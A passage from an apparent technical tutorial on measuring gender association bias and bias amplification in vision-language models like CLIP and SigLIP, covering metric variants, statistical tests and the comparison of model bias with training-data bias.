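Some studies report the mean absolute gap instead, which is 0.10 in this example. The mean depends heavily on which occupations are on the list. Adding seven occupations with no gap lowers it to 0.03, while the maximum stays at 0.20. Removing "librarian" raises the mean to 0.15. Means are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same list. The weakness of the maximum is that it doesn't reflect the smaller gaps. It would still be 0.20 if all the other occupations had gaps of 0.19. Publishing the whole table avoids both problems.

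### Three versions in practice

Researchers at Google DeepMind have measured association bias in three ways, each of which puts a different question to the model.

| Version | What the model compares | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|
| Empty string (CLIP, 2024) | An occupation's name and an empty caption, for one picture | Mean absolute gap over occupations |
| Two pictures (SigLIP, 2024) | A man's picture and a woman's picture, for one occupation | Largest gap over occupations |
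| Paired labels (SigLIP, 2025) | Two labels such as "secretary" and "manager", for one picture | The preference for each gender and each pair |

To measure association bias in their CLIP models, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used two captions at a time, the name of an occupation and an empty string. They averaged the occupation's probability over all pictures of perceived men and over all pictures of perceived women, then took the absolute gap between the two averages. Their definition uses the largest gap across occupations, but they reported the mean gap, with the median in an appendix. Because each occupation is compared only with the empty string, adding another occupation to the list does not change the existing probabilities.

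However, the empty caption is an arbitrary point of comparison. Suppose the temperature is 0.01, and the similarity score for "nurse" is 0.01 above the empty caption's on pictures of women and 0.01 below it on pictures of men. The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46. If the score for "nurse" is instead 0.05 above the empty caption's on pictures of women and 0.03 above it on pictures of men, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, a gap of only 0.04. In both cases, the score relative to the empty caption is 0.02 higher for women than for men. The empty caption may also fit one gender's pictures better than the other's, which would shift the gap for every occupation in the same direction.

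**Two pictures.** For SigLIP, whose scores are not calibrated, the same researchers drew one picture of a man and one of a woman at random and had the model choose which showed a person with a given occupation. If $w$ is the share of such pairs in which the model chooses the woman, the score for that occupation is

$$\left| w - (1-w) \right| = \left| 2w - 1 \right|$$

The highest score in the study, 38.8% on FairFace, therefore means that the model selected one gender in 69.4% of pairs and the other in 30.6%. Like a preference rate, this score doesn't depend on the temperature, the offset, or the size of the differences. The model also can't select "both" or "neither".

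The two-picture version can reverse the direction of a bias. Suppose a model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.9 on a third of the women's pictures, 0 on the other women's pictures, and 0.1 on every man's picture. The averages are 0.30 and 0.10, as in the invented example. But the woman's picture has the higher probability in only a third of the pairs, so this version gives a bias of 0.33 towards men.

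**Paired labels.** Wang and colleagues used FairFace and recorded how often the model preferred one label to another for men and for women. These are the results for the largest model they trained on 100 billion image-text pairs:

| Label pair | First label preferred, women | First label preferred, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper or homeowner | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Librarian or scientist | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
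| Nurse or doctor | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Receptionist or executive | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Secretary or manager | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The model ranked "secretary" above "manager" for most men as well as most women. Association bias is only the gap of 0.33 between the two groups, not this overall tendency. The gap could arise because "secretary" fits women's faces better, because "manager" fits men's faces better, or both. To separate these effects, an auditor would have to test each label against the same alternative label.

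The five pairs contrast lower-status labels with higher-status ones, so they test for a particular stereotype. A broad list of occupations would probably include many with smaller gaps. It would therefore be a mistake to rank models by comparing a paired-label gap for one with an empty-string gap for another.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

For a yes-or-no decision $\hat{Y}$ and two groups $A=0$ and $A=1$, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, write demographic parity as

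$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

Association bias replaces the decision with an average probability and checks many labels at once. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, 2021) had already defined parity for average scores as a limit on the difference between the highest and lowest group averages. For a single label, this difference equals the association bias when there are two groups, but the two can differ when there are more, because association bias compares each group with everyone else. For example, if three groups of equal size have averages of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the difference between the highest and lowest is 0.20, while the association bias is 0.15.

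Equalized odds also takes the correct answer into account. It compares how often the classifier labels women and men as nurses, separately for actual nurses and for everyone else. A classifier can satisfy one criterion and violate the other. Suppose a test set has 100 women, of whom 20 are nurses, and 100 men, of whom 5 are nurses. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds but has an association bias of 0.15. A second classifier labels all the nurses correctly but also labels 15 other men as nurses. It has no association bias, because it labels 20 people in each group as nurses, but it violates equalized odds, because it mislabels 16% of the men who are not nurses and none of the women.

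This example illustrates two objections to demographic parity that Hardt and colleagues take from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. Demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the true rates differ between groups, and it allows careless treatment of one group if the overall rates match.

In general, if a classifier satisfies equalized odds with a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, and the true shares of nurses are $r_w$ among women and $r_m$ among men, then the gap is

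$$(t-f)(r_w-r_m)$$

The gap is zero only if the true shares are equal or the classifier labels nurses and non-nurses as nurses at the same rate. So when the true shares differ, a useful classifier can't satisfy both criteria. With $t = 0.8$, $f = 0.1$ and the shares above, the gap is 0.105.

Demographic parity is practical because it can be computed without knowing the correct answers. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026), a paper on combining the judgments of several annotators, uses it for this reason. FairFace and UTKFace don't record anyone's occupation, so an auditor can't compute true and false positive rates for occupations on them.

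FACET records occupations. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) ran CLIP on 25,416 FACET images and tested 42 occupations separately, correcting for multiple tests. Nineteen occupations showed statistically significant gender disparities, and seven showed significant age disparities. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) also used correct labels, and found that the relationship between a model's confidence and its accuracy differed by perceived gender.

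However, knowing the correct answers isn't always enough to judge whether a classifier is fair. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can have identical statistics for predictions, groups and true outcomes, even though people might judge one fair and the other unfair. Association bias uses even less information, so it can't show whether a gap comes from a person's gender or from the hospital in the background.

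### True label rates and face images

The objection about true rates seems weaker for face images. A cropped face shows little about a person's job, so no model could identify nurses perfectly. If a model gives "nurse" a higher probability for women, it is probably relying on gender or something closely related to it.

But gender is evidence about occupation. In the US figures that Marin-Llobet and colleagues used, 87% of nurses are women. If 2% of people were nurses and half of people were women, about 3.5% of women and 0.5% of men would be nurses. A forecaster who saw only a person's gender should then assign women a probability of being a nurse that is 0.03 higher than men's. This would explain very little of the 0.20 gap in the invented example, although probabilities measured against an empty caption are not forecasts of this kind.

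True rates matter far more when the labels come in pairs. Suppose there are three nurses for every doctor, and that 87% of the nurses and 40% of the doctors are women. Among people in these two jobs, 87% of the women and 39% of the men are nurses. The gap is 0.47, close to the 0.49 that Wang and colleagues' model showed for "nurse" and "doctor". The figures for doctors are invented, so the example doesn't explain the model's result, but it shows that a large gap between paired labels can be consistent with accurate prediction. Anyone who wants a gap of zero has to argue for it on fairness grounds, as with the even split for the parked car.

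An image cropped to the face may also show evidence of the person's occupation, such as a surgical cap or a military collar.

The groups may also differ in age. If the women in a data set are younger than the men, the average score for "student" may be higher for women even if the model scores women and men of the same age alike. *Optimal Fair Aggregation* makes the more general point that a label can show no disparity among people with the same features and still show one overall, because the features are distributed differently across the groups. FairFace and UTKFace both record age, so an auditor can compute the gaps within each age group.

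The reply does not work at all for MIAP, because its scenes often show people at work, and the women and men in them may really have different jobs. A model that recognised every job correctly would then have a positive score, and that score can't be calculated because MIAP has no occupation labels.

### How a maximum turns noise into bias

Suppose an unbiased model answers yes or no to each of 20 labels, with each answer independent and equally likely to be either. An auditor tests it on 100 pictures of women and 100 of men. For any one label, the shares of yes answers for women and men will typically differ by about 0.05 by chance. But the auditor reports the largest of the 20 gaps, which has a median of about 0.15.

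To see why, note that the standard deviation of each gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100}+\frac{0.25}{100}} \approx 0.071$$

The largest gap has an even chance of staying below its median, so each of the 20 gaps must stay below that value with probability $0.5^{1/20}$, or 0.966. For a normal distribution, the median is then 2.12 standard deviations, which is 0.15. The table gives the median for other cases.

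| Pictures per group | 1 label | 20 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.02 |

Real scores will usually be less noisy than this, because probabilities vary less than yes-or-no answers and because scores for related labels, such as "nurse" and "doctor", tend to rise and fall together, which has the same effect as shortening the list. This noise hardly affects a comparison of women with men on a data set as large as FairFace, but it matters for small test sets and for small groups within large ones.

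The mean absolute gap is also above zero for an unbiased model, at about 0.06 with 100 pictures per group, but it doesn't grow with the number of labels.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward error in common measures of how a model's performance varies between groups. These include the largest deviation from the average and the mean absolute deviation. The variance has the same problem, but its error has a simple formula, so it can be corrected. For two groups and one label, the formula amounts to

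$$\mathbb{E}[D^2] = \delta^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_m^2$$

where $D$ is the measured gap, $\delta$ is the true gap, and $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_m^2$ are the sampling variances of the two averages. If the measured gap is 0.15 and each variance is 0.0025, subtracting the variances from $0.15^2$ leaves 0.0175, which corresponds to a gap of 0.13.

In an example with real income data, uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences between groups. After Lum and colleagues corrected for the noise, the differences were no longer significant.

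This correction works on average for a label that the auditor chose in advance. It isn't enough for a label chosen because its gap was the largest, since that gap is likely to include unusually large noise. The auditor can avoid this problem by splitting the pictures in half, finding the label with the largest gap in one half, and measuring its gap in the other. The signed gap in the second half is not inflated by the selection, although the chosen label may not be the one with the largest true gap.

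### Bootstrap intervals and label swaps

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a gap would change with a different sample of pictures. In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) computed such intervals for four CLIP-type models, using 110 pictures of men's faces and 110 of women's. They drew 110 pictures from each group at random with replacement, recomputed the gap for each caption, and repeated this 1,000 times to get 95% intervals. Their gaps were differences in average similarity, but the method also works for differences in probability. If a data set has several photographs of the same person, the auditor should resample people instead of pictures.

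The same study used a label swap to find out how large the gaps would be if gender made no difference. The researchers pooled all the faces, randomly split them into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputed the mean absolute gap. For one model, this gave 0.21, compared with 0.42 for the real groups.

The study's numbers are inconsistent, so it is more useful as a description of the method than as evidence about the models. Five of its six intervals for categories of work don't contain the corresponding estimates. For domestic labour, for example, the interval runs from 0.097 to 0.080, while the estimate is 1.180. The study also gives the number of captions as 150 in one place and 320 in another.

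Bootstrap intervals work well for one label but badly for the maximum over many labels. The unbiased model with 20 labels has a true score of 0 and a typical measured score of 0.15. Each bootstrap sample adds new noise to the noise already in the data, so the bootstrap scores are typically around 0.21. An interval based on them will almost never include 0. Lum and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, and their "double-corrected" estimate of the variance subtracts both sources of noise.

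To test a maximum, it is better to use a label swap:

1. Compute the largest gap with the real gender labels.
2. Shuffle the gender labels among the pictures, keeping the size of each group the same.
3. Recompute every gap and record the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. Find the share of shuffles in which the largest gap was at least as big as the real one.

If the share is below 5%, chance is an unlikely explanation. In the example with 20 labels and 100 pictures per group, the real maximum would have to exceed about 0.21 to meet this threshold. Each picture keeps all its label scores when its gender label changes, so the test accounts for correlated labels. Comparing the real score only with the average shuffled score, as in the 0.42 and 0.21 above, doesn't show how often chance would produce the real score.

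*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) explains that the label swap is exact only for the hypothesis that the two groups have the same distribution of scores, whereas association bias concerns only their averages. Suppose the scores for "nurse" have the same true average for both genders, but a standard deviation of 0.3 over 100 pictures of women and 0.1 over 1,000 pictures of men. The gap between the two averages then has a standard deviation of 0.030, but the shuffled gaps have a standard deviation of only 0.014. As a result, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about 37% of the time.

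The solution that DiCiccio and colleagues propose is to divide the gap by its own standard error, both for the real labels and in every shuffle:

$$\frac{\bar{x}_w-\bar{x}_m}{\sqrt{s_w^2/n_w+s_m^2/n_m}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's average, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $n$ is the number of pictures in it. Making the groups equal in size also largely removes the problem in this example. For a single label with yes-or-no answers, the ordinary swap is valid because the share of yes answers determines the whole distribution.

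### Measuring bias by sample size

The number of pictures needed to detect a gap can itself serve as a measure of bias. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, propose this for error rates: the more samples a statistical test needs to tell two groups apart, the less biased the classifier. For error rates $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the number needed in each group is approximately

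$$N = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{z_\alpha+z_\beta}{\arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}-\arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}}\right)^2$$

where $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ are constants that depend on how often the test may raise a false alarm or miss a real difference.

With the settings Ivrissimtzis and colleagues chose, detecting a difference between 20% and 30% takes 319 samples. A difference between 10% and 20% takes 213, and one between 0% and 10% takes only 42. The gap is 10 percentage points each time, but it counts as more serious under this measure when the rates are low.

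This can change how classifiers rank. Of five face recognition systems, one had error rates of 35% for Asian women and 20% for Asian men, the largest gap of the five. But it ranked as the second least biased by sample size, because errors were common in both groups.

The formula could be adapted to association bias by replacing error rates with the shares of women and men who get a label. If the figures in the invented example were such shares, detecting the gap would take about 65 pictures per group for "nurse" and about 270 for "engineer", and no number would be enough for "librarian". The adaptation could help with rare labels, whose absolute gaps are always small and so seldom determine the maximum. Many people would find it more troubling if a model labelled 10% of women and no men as nurses than if it labelled 50% of women and 40% of men as nurses, although the absolute gap is the same.

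However, the formula assumes yes-or-no outcomes, so average probabilities would need a version that uses their actual spread. The value of $N$ also depends on the chosen test and settings, which is why its inventors use it only to rank classifiers. The formula also treats the measured rates as exact, so an auditor still needs a label swap or an interval to tell whether a gap is real.

### Errors in group labels

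Everything so far assumes that the group labels are right. Suppose that a share $a$ of the people labelled as women are men, and a share $b$ of those labelled as men are women. If the errors have nothing to do with the model's output, each group's average mixes the two true averages, and the measured gap is

$$(1-a-b) \times \text{true gap}$$

With errors of 5% and 10%, a true gap of 0.20 is measured as 0.17. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, use an identity of this kind to train fair classifiers with unreliable group labels. They only need to set a stricter limit on the measured gap. To keep the true gap below 0.10 with these error rates, for example, the measured gap must stay below 0.085.

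Errors related to the model's output can instead create a gap. Suppose a model labels 10 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men as firefighters, so it has no bias. If annotators mistake five of those ten women for men because of their gear, the rates become 5 in 95 for women and 15 in 105 for men, a gap of 0.09. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), a study of disparities between groups whose membership researchers have to estimate, identifies this dependence as a key factor in the error.

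The risk is greatest when a program assigns the groups. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) notes that many large image collections have no group labels, and that a classifier's labels are likely to be noisy. For example, the caption of one picture in the 2024 study's training data describes "a male doctor" in green scrubs, but the image classifier that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used labelled the person as a woman. If the classifier that assigns the groups and the model under test learned from similar pictures, they may make the same mistakes, and the formula above no longer applies.

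An auditor can have people check a random sample of the labels, but should compare error rates between model outputs as well as measuring the overall rate. In the firefighter example, only 5 of 200 labels are wrong, but they belong to a quarter of the people labelled as firefighters.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest that future work use Casual Conversations, a data set in which people stated their own gender. This removes the annotators' guesses but also changes what the bias score measures. A model's predictions depend on how people look, so perceived gender is the better category for studying the effect of appearance. Using self-identified gender measures how the model treats people who describe themselves as women or men, including those whom strangers often misgender.

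### What two categories leave out

A comparison of women with men omits everyone the annotators placed in neither category, including the people in the 40% of MIAP's boxes marked "unknown". The score therefore describes the model's behaviour only towards people whose gender seemed clear. An auditor can treat "unknown" as a third group and report its average for each label, though this group mixes children, distant figures and people of ambiguous appearance.

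FACET has a category for non-binary people, but MIAP does not. Including one would be more justified in a data set where people report their own gender. The definition of association bias allows any number of groups.

Comparing two broad categories can also hide differences within them. Suppose a model gives "housekeeper" an average of 0.10 for men, 0.20 for older women and 0 for younger women. If there are equally many older and younger women, the average for women is also 0.10, and the gender gap is zero. Treating each combination of age and gender as a group would reveal the difference between older and younger women.

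Measuring gaps for combinations of groups adds noise. Two genders and the seven race groups in FairFace make 14 combinations, so with 20 labels the maximum is taken over 280 gaps. Some combinations may also be very small. In the income data that Lum and colleagues used, some combinations of race and gender had fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band had only one. They warn that leaving out small groups can further marginalise already marginalised people. An auditor can keep these groups in the table, give an interval for each gap, and shuffle the labels of all the groups together when testing the maximum.

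## Comparing the model with its data

A classifier may reproduce a skew towards men in its data, or it may exaggerate it. If it only reproduces the skew, the developer has to change the data or correct the skew that the data and model share. If it exaggerates the skew, which researchers call bias amplification, then the training or the way people turn the model's outputs into answers has added to it. To detect amplification, an auditor needs an annotation and a prediction for every picture in the same collection.

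### When the two scores are equal

Take 1,000 portraits, of which 800 show men. If the model's probabilities for "man" average 0.8 over these portraits, the model is calibrated in the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_k(x)] = \mathbb{E}[s_k] \quad \text{for every group } k$$

The formulas for data and model representation bias differ only in which of these two averages they subtract from the target. If the two averages are equal for every group, all the gaps are equal too, including the largest. In this example, both scores are 0.30 with an even target.

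For association bias, the averages have to match inside and outside each group:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_r(x) \mid s_k = 1] = \mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 1], \qquad \mathbb{E}[f_r(x) \mid s_k = 0] = \mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 0]$$

A model can match the overall rate in its data and still exaggerate the gap between groups. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of women and men, and 20% of the women and 8% of the men are nurses, so the overall rate is 14%. A model that averages 0.26 for women and 0.02 for men also averages 0.14 overall, but its gap is 0.24, twice the gap in the data.

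Calibration in the mean is a weak standard. If 80% of the portraits show men, a model can meet it by giving every portrait 0.8 for "man" without using the picture. Ordinary calibration, which has to hold at every score, implies calibration in the mean, but the reverse is not true. For example, if a model gives half of the portraits 0.9 and the other half 0.7, and men make up 80% of each half, its average score is correct but it is miscalibrated at both scores.

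Some classifiers meet this standard automatically on their training data. Suppose a classifier computes $f(x) = \sigma(u(x) + b)$, where $b$ is an adjustable offset for the label "man", and training minimises the log loss. The derivative of the loss on one picture with respect to $b$ is $f(x) - s$. At the minimum these derivatives average zero, so the average prediction equals the share of men. This need not hold for CLIP, because it has no separate offset for the caption "man".

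### How far apart the scores can be

When the averages don't match, the mismatch limits how far the two scores can differ. For any group, the distance from the target to the model's average is at most the distance from the target to the data's share plus the distance from there to the model's average:

$$\left|\pi_k - \mathbb{E}[f_k]\right| \le \left|\pi_k - \mathbb{E}[s_k]\right| + \left|\mathbb{E}[f_k] - \mathbb{E}[s_k]\right|$$

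Taking the largest value of each term shows that the model's score exceeds the data's by at most the largest mismatch. The same argument works with the model and the data swapped, so

$$\left|\text{RB}_{\text{model}} - \text{RB}_{\text{data}}\right| \le \max_k \left|\mathbb{E}[f_k] - \mathbb{E}[s_k]\right|$$

where RB stands for representation bias.

For association bias (AB), write $e^1_{kr}$ for the model's average error on label $r$ inside group $k$, which is $\mathbb{E}[f_r - y_r \mid s_k = 1]$, and $e^0_{kr}$ for its average error outside the group. Subtracting the gap in the data from the gap in the model leaves exactly $e^1_{kr} - e^0_{kr}$, and therefore

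$$\left|\text{AB}_{\text{model}} - \text{AB}_{\text{data}}\right| \le \max_{k,r}\left|e^1_{kr} - e^0_{kr}\right|$$

The invented model from the last section gave "nurse" an average of 0.30 for women and 0.10 for men. With the data rates above, the comparison is:

| "Nurse" | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

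The model's gap exceeds the data's by 0.08, which is the difference between the two calibration errors. If the model had overestimated both groups by 0.10, it would have been worse calibrated, but its gap would have equaled the data's gap of 0.12.

The easiest method is to subtract each picture's annotation (0 or 1) from its predicted probability, average the results separately for women and men, and take the difference between the two averages. With 1,000 pictures per group and these rates, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.03 if the predictions carried no information about who is a nurse, and smaller if they did.

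*The impossibility of "fairness"* (Miconi, 2017) gives figures for COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Among Black defendants, 51.4% reoffended and the program classed 58.8% as high risk. Among white defendants, 39.3% reoffended and it classed 34.8% as high risk. The share classed as high risk was 7.4 percentage points too high for Black defendants and 4.5 points too low for white defendants, which widened the gap between the groups from 12.1 points in the outcomes to 24.0 points in the predictions.

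### Compare signed averages

Subtracting one bias score from the other can hide a very large mismatch. For example, if 80% of the people in the data are men and the target is an even split, the data score is 0.30.

| Model's average p(man) | Model score | Model score minus data score | Model average minus data share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
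| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.10 | −0.70 |

A model that averages 0.20 gets the same score as the data, although the two averages are 60 percentage points apart. If the model averages 0.10, an auditor who compares only the scores would conclude that it has amplified the data's lean towards men, when it leans strongly towards women. The auditor should therefore compare the averages and keep the sign of the difference. The data shares, like the target, must cover only the pictures that show a man or a woman.

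Comparing association bias scores can also hide changes, because the largest gap may belong to a different label in the model than in the data. In the invented example, the model's gap for "engineer" was −0.10. If the gap in the data is −0.20, both association bias scores are 0.20, the data's because of "engineer" and the model's because of "nurse". The scores are equal even though the model has widened the gap for "nurse" by 0.08 and halved the gap for "engineer". Comparing the gaps label by label avoids this problem.

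### Counting decisions instead of averaging probabilities

A model can match its data on average and still amplify the skew once someone turns its probabilities into decisions. If 75% of the people in a set of blurred photographs are men and the model can't distinguish them from the others, its best prediction is a 0.75 probability of "man" for every photograph. The average prediction matches the data, but "man" is the more probable label every time, so the preference rate is 100%.

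In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) define amplification for yes-or-no decisions as the share of examples the classifier labels "yes" minus the share whose true label is "yes". They prove that even the most accurate classifier can amplify a skew. In one of their cases, 75% of examples belong to one class, and the evidence separates the classes only weakly. Their formula implies that the most accurate classifier assigns about 99% of examples to the larger class. Any change that removed this excess would make the classifier less accurate.

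They also found that some amplification serves no purpose. Classifiers trained on too little data tend to rely too heavily on many weakly predictive features. If more of these features point to one class than to the other, the model predicts that class too often, even when the classes are equally common. Removing such features from a network that labelled celebrity photographs as "attractive" eliminated 95% of the bias in its predictions.

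An auditor should not compare a SigLIP model's preference rate directly with the share of men in its data. If the rate is 85% and the data has 75% men, the difference could reflect a real excess in the model or just the effect of choosing one caption every time.

### One set of pictures for both scores

All of these comparisons assume that the data score and the model score describe the same distribution of pictures. Suppose men make up 90% of the people in sports pictures and 50% in portraits, and a model matches both figures exactly. If its training data contain equal numbers of people in each kind of picture, 70% of the people in the data are men. An auditor who tests the model only on sports pictures gets an average of 0.9 and could report an amplification of 0.2 that does not exist.

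Published scores for CLIP don't meet this condition. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained their models on WebLI, a collection of pictures and captions from the web, but measured the two biases on ImageNet and on three labelled sets of pictures of people. Their results can show whether a change in the training data lowers a model's score, but not whether the model is more biased than WebLI. The three sets also lack the occupation labels needed to compute data rates, and ImageNet pictures without people have no share of men for the model to match.

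Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) measured how much a mismatch can matter in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They studied Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, and LAION, the public collection it learned from. For 62 occupations, they compared the share of women in generated pictures with the share in training pictures whose captions named the occupation. For example, women made up 25% of engineers in the training pictures but 10% in the generated ones.

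But the captions and the prompts were not alike. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" leaves gender open, whereas 59.5% of the captions stated it, often because the person was an exception. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. Among engineers whose captions did not mention gender, 10% were women, the same as in the generated pictures. The researchers then made the comparison progressively fairer:

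| Texts compared | Average amplification, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Short prompts and all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Short prompts and captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Short prompts and the captions most similar to them | 6.76 |
| Short prompts and similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |
| The captions without gender words, used as prompts | 2.05 |

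The figure of 0.68 is too favorable, because the program mostly followed the gender stated in the caption. The 2.05 is a better test, and it is still only a sixth of the original 12.57. Someone who types a short prompt still gets engineers who are 90% men, and the study changes only the explanation for that result. Seshadri and colleagues also subtracted absolute deviations from 50%, so they had to leave out occupations that leaned one way in the data and the other way in the output. A signed comparison could have kept them.

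Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison between CLIP and its own training data in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used software to label the perceived gender of almost 200 million people in that collection. It labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women, and the rest were unclear or in boxes with several people. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor", they computed the share of women in pictures whose captions used the word, and compared it with how strongly CLIP linked the word to pictures of women. A straight line fitted across the categories explained 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias when the test pictures came from LAION, but only 57% and 64% with two outside sets.

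This is strong evidence that the model's associations follow its data, but it doesn't measure amplification. The data bias is a share of pictures and the model bias is a standardised difference in similarity, so one can't be subtracted from the other. If every association in the model doubled in strength, the line would be steeper but the 71% would not change.

An auditor with access to the training data can meet the condition by setting aside a random sample before training, annotating the people in it, and computing both scores on that sample. Annotation errors would shift the data rates and so look like calibration errors in the model.

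### Measures of amplification since 2017

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the first measure of this kind for image recognition. For each activity or object $o$ and gender $g$, they counted how often the two occurred together, $c(o,g)$, and computed the gender's share:

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

"Men Also Like Shopping" measures how much a model amplifies the gender imbalance in its training data. For each label where one gender has more than half of the training pictures, it takes the increase in that gender's share from the training data to the model's predictions, then averages these increases. In a data set of everyday activities, men were 33% of the people cooking in the training pictures and 16% in the predictions. The average increase was 0.050 over all activities, and 0.072 over those where one gender had a share of at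 least 70%. The measure assumes that the test pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures, so it doesn't need labels for them.

This share is the proportion of nurses who are women, whereas association bias compares the proportion of women who are nurses with the proportion of men who are. In the invented example, with equal numbers of women and men, women's share of the nurses rises from 71% in the data to 75% in the model. If the model instead doubled both rates, to 0.40 and 0.16, the share would stay at 71% and the 2017 measure would show no amplification, even though the association gap would have doubled to 0.24.

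Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three faults in the measure. One is that it ignores negative associations, which can produce odd results with more than two groups. Another is that it compares each share with an even split instead of the group's share of the whole data set. In COCO, 56% of the people pictured with ovens are men, so the measure associated ovens with men. But COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so ovens are associated with women. When a model exaggerated that association, the measure showed a reduction in bias of 0.10.

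The remaining fault is that this comparison doesn't show where the error comes from. Men made up 70% of the people with keyboards in the data but 83% in the predictions. The model could be wrongly predicting keyboards in pictures of men, or wrongly predicting men in pictures with keyboards. Measuring the two separately showed that it predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men and predicted men too often in pictures with keyboards, so the error came from how it predicted gender.

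Their replacement has a version for each direction. With $A_a$ for membership of group $a$, $T_t$ for label $t$, and hats for the model's predictions, it is

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\rightarrow} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{a,t} \left[ y_{at}\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\Delta_{at} \right]$$

$$y_{at} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(T_t{=}1 \mid A_a{=}1) > P(T_t{=}1) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

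$$\Delta_{at} = \begin{cases} P(\hat{T}_t{=}1 \mid A_a{=}1) - P(T_t{=}1 \mid A_a{=}1) & \text{for } A \to T \\ P(\hat{A}_a{=}1 \mid T_t{=}1) - P(A_a{=}1 \mid T_t{=}1) & \text{for } T \to A \end{cases}$$

The switch $y_{at}$ is 1 if the group and the label occur together more often than they would by chance, so a positive result always means that the model has strengthened an association in the data. In the $A \to T$ version, $\Delta_{at}$ is the calibration error within a group. If the averages in the nurse example were shares of yes-or-no decisions, the error of 0.10 for women would count as positive and the error of 0.02 for men as negative, giving $(0.10 - 0.02)/2 = 0.04$, half the excess calculated earlier.

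Wang and Russakovsky also show how much calibration in the mean can matter. The COCO model from the 2017 study labelled 75.6% of people as men, while the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the model's cut-off for "man" until the two shares matched, amplification on the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The 2017 study's correction method, which limits the gender ratio for each object, had reduced it only to 0.021.

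In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall et al. (2022) used the $A \to T$ version to study when amplification occurs. They inverted some of the images to create two artificial groups in place of social groups, which let them set the association between group and label exactly. They drew the training and test images from the same distribution. Amplification was absent when group and label had no association, and it usually grew as the association strengthened, until the association was nearly total.

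Very small and very large networks amplified bias more than those in between, and amplification was strongest early in training. Hall and colleagues suspected that the networks used the group as a shortcut because it was easier to recognise than the label. When they made inversion the label and the object the group, the networks reduced the bias early in training instead of amplifying it. They counted decisions, so some of the amplification may come from the effect that Leino and colleagues describe. Inversion is also very different from perceived gender, which can be harder to recognise than some objects and easier than others.

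**Later measures.** Most later work repairs or extends the directional measure. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) extends it to combinations of several labels. *DPA* (2024) tested this extension and the original 2021 measure on simulated data. The extension showed amplification in every case. The 2021 measure was zero whenever the data were balanced, however biased the model was. This is because no pair in balanced data occurs together more often than chance predicts, so every switch is 0, and an increase for one group cancels an equal decrease for the other. The paper's own measure, also called DPA, is based on how well one attribute predicts the other, and it detects a bias that appears only in the model.

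*A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) applies the idea of direction to image captions. An earlier measure for captions could give different results depending on the software used to encode the sentences. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) notes that averaging over all combinations gives rare ones too much influence. It proposes leaving out combinations below a minimum count or weighting each by its frequency. It also warns that a difference between training and test data can look like amplification by the model.

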